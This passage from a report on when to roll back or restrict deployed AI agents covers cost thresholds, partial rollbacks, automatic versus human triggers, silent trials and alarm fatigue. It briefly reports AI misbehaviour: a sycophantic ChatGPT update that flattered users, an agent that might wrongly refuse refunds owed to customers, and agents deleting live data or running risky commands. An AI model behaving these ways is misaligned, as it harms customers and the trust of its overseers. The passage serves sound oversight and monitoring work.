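L is much larger when an agent can do something permanent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an agent that deletes a server holding live customer data with no backup. If the deletion cost the company $5 million, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, and very weak evidence would justify stopping the agent.

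However, L is an average over all the faults a bad version might have. If only one bad version in 100 would delete customer data, that risk adds $50,000 to L and lowers the threshold from 10% to 8%. The very low threshold applies when the alarm itself points to permanent harm, such as a log entry showing that the agent tried to delete a customer's account. A company therefore needs different thresholds for different alarms.

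Since a rollback can't restore the data, Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes live and placing stricter controls on them. Existing research is of little use for repairing the damage afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 included any way to roll back, and even fewer included a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

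### Cheaper steps than a rollback

So far the only choices have been to roll back or do nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends intermediate steps, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down, in proportion to how serious the problem is. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposed similar steps for AI models, including limits on how often people can use a model and which tools it can reach. Both papers give expert advice but don't test how well the steps work. The retailer's main options are listed below, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

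| Step | Effect if the version is bad | Cost if it is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pause expansion | No more customers get it | Other customers wait longer for it |
| Cut its traffic | Fewer customers meet the fault | Some customers return to the old version |
| Remove a permission | The agent can't pay refunds, for example | Staff have to do that work |
| Ask a person | Someone may find the cause | An interruption, and perhaps less trust in the next alarm |
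| Roll back | No customers get it | The full cost of a false rollback |

A partial rollback can limit the harm while engineers gather evidence. Suppose the retailer's new version has handled all 20,000 conversations a day for a week when the failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. The version might have a fault that has only just appeared, or the courier might be losing parcels, in which case the old version would fail just as often. The engineers can't tell which, because no customers are using the old version, so they send half of all new conversations to it and compare the failure rates. Shamieh, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of comparison in *Designing feedback loops for progressive delivery*.

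In four hours, each version handles about 1,670 conversations. If the engineers blame the new version whenever its failure rate is at least one percentage point higher than the old one's, they will be right nearly nine times in ten. After eight hours, they will be right about 19 times in 20.

If the new version is at fault, about 33 extra conversations fail during the four-hour comparison, which costs $330 at $10 each. L is now only this $330, which the retailer would save by rolling back immediately. A false rollback would cost $6,000 if it delayed an improvement by three days, as in the earlier example, so the threshold rises to about 95%. The comparison will sometimes mislead the engineers. If they wrongly dismissed a fault and it continued for another three days, the threshold would be about 75%, which is still far more certainty than most alarms provide.

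The retailer could also stop the new version from paying refunds during the comparison. If 5% of the new version's conversations lead to a refund, staff would have to handle about 80 refunds. The comparison is safe only if the old version can still read the current data.

The best test of graded responses had mixed results. Sadeghian and colleagues simulated their system of alerts, retraining and rollbacks for prediction models on 13 data streams. Each retrained model first handled 20% of the cases, in a "canary" stage, and then all of them. The system rolled it back if it did worse than the old model. When retraining cost little, removing the canary stage, and the rollbacks with it, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. In a simpler version of the system, the canary stage rejected up to 57 models in one run, many of which would have been improvements. When retraining cost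 more, the full system beat three simpler policies on four of the streams, but only within a limited range of costs.

These models needed retraining because the world had changed, so a rollback often restored an outdated version. The retailer's old version usually still works well, so a false rollback does less harm. But a company that updates its agent to keep up with new products or prices is closer to the simulation, and should set a higher threshold.

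### Automatic action or human judgement

Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* recommends automatic rollback when a worse measurement can mean only one thing, as with crashes, errors and severe delays. It leaves rollback decisions based on engagement and revenue to people. Customers may spend less time in a product because they find what they want faster, and revenue varies a lot when only a few customers have the new version.

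This distinction is less clear for AI agents, because a slower version may just be reasoning for longer. For the retailer, failed calls to the payments system are a suitable signal for automatic rollback, but the total amount refunded is not, because a fall could mean either that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that it is refusing customers money they are owed.

Spotify also suggests a stricter limit for automatic rollback than for asking a person, for example a 1% false alarm rate instead of 5%. With ten independent measurements, false alarms would roll back about 10% of healthy releases and send about 40% to a person for review. Spotify says a false rollback wastes the team's time but doesn't harm users. That may be true of a new button, but rolling back a security fix can harm users by bringing back the vulnerability.

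The main arguments for automation are speed and attention. The messaging company Slack used to have its developers take turns watching dashboards during releases. Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* reports that they often lacked the confidence to make decisions, because each did the job only every few months. Slack replaced this rotation with ReleaseBot, which calculates how many standard deviations each measurement is from its average over the past three hours, and usually flags a difference of three or more. Someone investigates if one measurement is unusual, but if several are, Slack considers it reasonable to act before finding the cause.

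Slack's *Deploy Safety* sets a goal of 10 minutes to detect and fix a bad release automatically, and 20 minutes when people do it. The company introduced automatic rollbacks in April 2024. By January 2025, the hours of customer disruption caused by its own changes had fallen by 90% from their peak in early 2024. Automatic rollback probably caused only part of that drop, because Slack was running many other safety projects and a comparison with the worst quarter will nearly always show an improvement.

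The cost of leaving a bad version running for ten minutes varies widely. If a bad version doubled the retailer's failure rate to 10%, ten minutes would cost about $70. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of orders, or about $100 million every ten minutes. *Deployment Corrections* recommends automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly, and manual ones for decisions that need careful thought or problems the monitoring misses.

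An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how monitoring can miss a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and the model turned out to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. A trigger based on user ratings would have missed this, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

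OpenAI also responded in stages. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The case shows that experts can notice problems that measurements miss, but we can't tell from it how often their unease is justified, because OpenAI doesn't say how many good updates have also felt slightly off to its testers.

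Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on how well people do it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for ordering a medical test. Below the lower one, a doctor should do nothing, above the higher one the doctor should treat at once, and testing makes sense only in between. Kohn (2009) gives the expected cost of testing in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*. If s is the share of real problems that the check catches, f its false alarm rate and T its cost, then in the notation used here it is

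p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fC + T

Suppose the company has an engineer check each alarm before any rollback. The check costs $1,000, including the harm done during the check, catches 90% of bad versions, and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Leaving lost trust aside, checking is the best choice if the version has between about a 1% and a 49% chance of being bad. The company's alarms are right 33% of the time, so it should check them. This would cost $276,000 over the year, compared with $480,000 for rolling back every time.

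If distrust led engineers to dismiss 30% of the real alarms, checking would cost $708,000. Checking saves money only if engineers catch at least 81% of bad versions. Noisy alarms most need checking, but people are also most likely to dismiss them without a proper look.

Another approach is to decide by how easily the system could undo the action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that scores each proposed repair as

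1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

where B is how much of the service the repair would affect, Bmax is the largest such value among the options, and r is how reversible the repair is, from 0 to 1. The system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. It gives moving traffic a reversibility of 0.30, so it needs approval to do this on the largest scale but not at half that scale. A configuration rollback has a reversibility of 0.90 and therefore never needs approval. That seems too generous, given how often going back to an old version breaks something, and the score also ignores whether the repair is necessary.

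If a trigger refers the decision to a person, the company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets a postponed decision become a rollback after a time limit. The retailer might use this rule for suspicious refunds, but keep the new version at 5% of traffic if the alarm is about tone.

### Was the rollback needed?

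To estimate p and C, a company has to know which of its past rollbacks were false, but withdrawn versions no longer produce evidence.

Engineers can replay old traffic by giving the withdrawn version the messages that customers sent to the old version. This puts no customer at risk, but the replay is reliable only until the two versions act differently. If the withdrawn version asks for an order number where the old one offered a refund, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits.

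Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *AGENT-RISK*. They used 7,200 logged runs of an agent that carried out commands in an isolated test environment, and asked how much harm the agent would do if a stricter safety rule refused risky commands and let it try something else. The logs alone weren't enough to determine whether either of two such rules was acceptable, because they didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues then restored the environment to its state just before each refusal and let the agent continue. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

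The retailer could restore a copy of its payments system in the same way, but since it can't restore a customer, it would need a program to play that part, and the result would depend on how realistic the program was. The retailer should also record when each harmful action happens. Without this timing, the highest level of harm that Zhao and colleagues had to allow for was up to 2.5 times as high for rules that stop the agent altogether.

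Releasing the withdrawn version again to a small random group of real customers gives better evidence because it shows how they respond. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 7%, the retailer would need about 2,200 conversations with each version, which would take just over two days at 5% of traffic. If the withdrawn version was that much worse, about 44 more conversations would fail. That is a small harm for ordinary faults, but unacceptable if the alarm was about leaked personal data. In less serious cases, the retailer could run the test with refunds switched off, though it wouldn't learn how the version handles them.

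The retailer should leave the first day's results out of this test. The trigger fired because those results were unusually bad, so including them would make a healthy version look worse than it is. The retailer should also retest every version that is safe to retest, or a random sample of them. If engineers retest only the versions they think are healthy, they will overestimate how many rollbacks were false.

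A company can also run a trigger silently before letting it act. Hospitals call this a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for deploying models in hospitals, says such trials can expose broken data connections and estimate accuracy more realistically than old records do. Slack ran ReleaseBot alongside its developers for three months and found that it caught problems faster and more consistently than they did.

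Slack releases software 30 to 40 times a day, which gives it about 3,000 releases to learn from in three months. The retailer would have 25. If its trigger wrongly flagged 2 of 22 healthy versions, the true false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 29%. Only two or three versions would be bad, so the retailer would know almost nothing about recall. A release also adds little evidence if engineers withdraw it before the silent trigger has finished evaluating it.

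A silent trial also can't show what happens when people act on the alerts, and *DEPLOYR* treats that as the final test of a hospital model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance even in medicine, where they are common enough for researchers to review.

### Keeping triggers useful

A well-tuned trigger gets worse as the agent, its customers and the systems around it change. KL and colleagues found that Meta's checks drifted while their owners were busy with other work. Each trigger therefore needs an owner who sees its record and has time to correct it. The fall in Meta's false positive rate suggests that having such an owner helps, though Meta improved its default checks at the same time. Meta is also testing a model that suggests new limits. In early results on about 5% of services, the suggested limits were 30% looser without reducing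 recall.

The reason for a mute can help determine how long it should last. ReleaseBot compares each measurement with the past three hours, so a harmless change, such as a new feature that writes more to the logs, will look unusual for three hours and then look normal. Slack gives engineers a button that silences a measurement for those three hours. This is sensible practice, but Slack doesn't report whether it prevented any missed failures.

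Teams should review overrides one by one, since some are justified. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking how many alerts people get, how many need action, how quickly people respond, why they override alerts and what happens afterwards. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes Clickbusters, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's ten-step process for reviewing alerts. With only 17 alarms a year, the retailer could look into every override in an afternoon.

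Planted failures can show whether people still respond. Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Many countries therefore require software that adds fake weapons to some X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners as soon as they correctly spot one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which planted targets helped people find rare ones. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the fake images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. Nobody appears to have tested the method on engineers who watch AI agents.

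Once a month, the retailer could add a batch of made-up failed conversations to the records its trigger checks and see whether the engineer on duty investigates. Twelve tests a year would raise the share of alarms that deserve a response from 47% to 69% (20 of 29), so engineers would have more reason to take each one seriously. The tests must not affect real customers, and engineers should learn afterwards that the alarm was a test, or they will count it as another false alarm.

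A well-tested rollback helps little if engineers are reluctant to use it. Slack found that engineers avoided unfamiliar rollback tools during incidents for fear of making things worse, even when colleagues assured them the tools were safe. It now trains teams directly and encourages them to use the tools often, including for minor problems.
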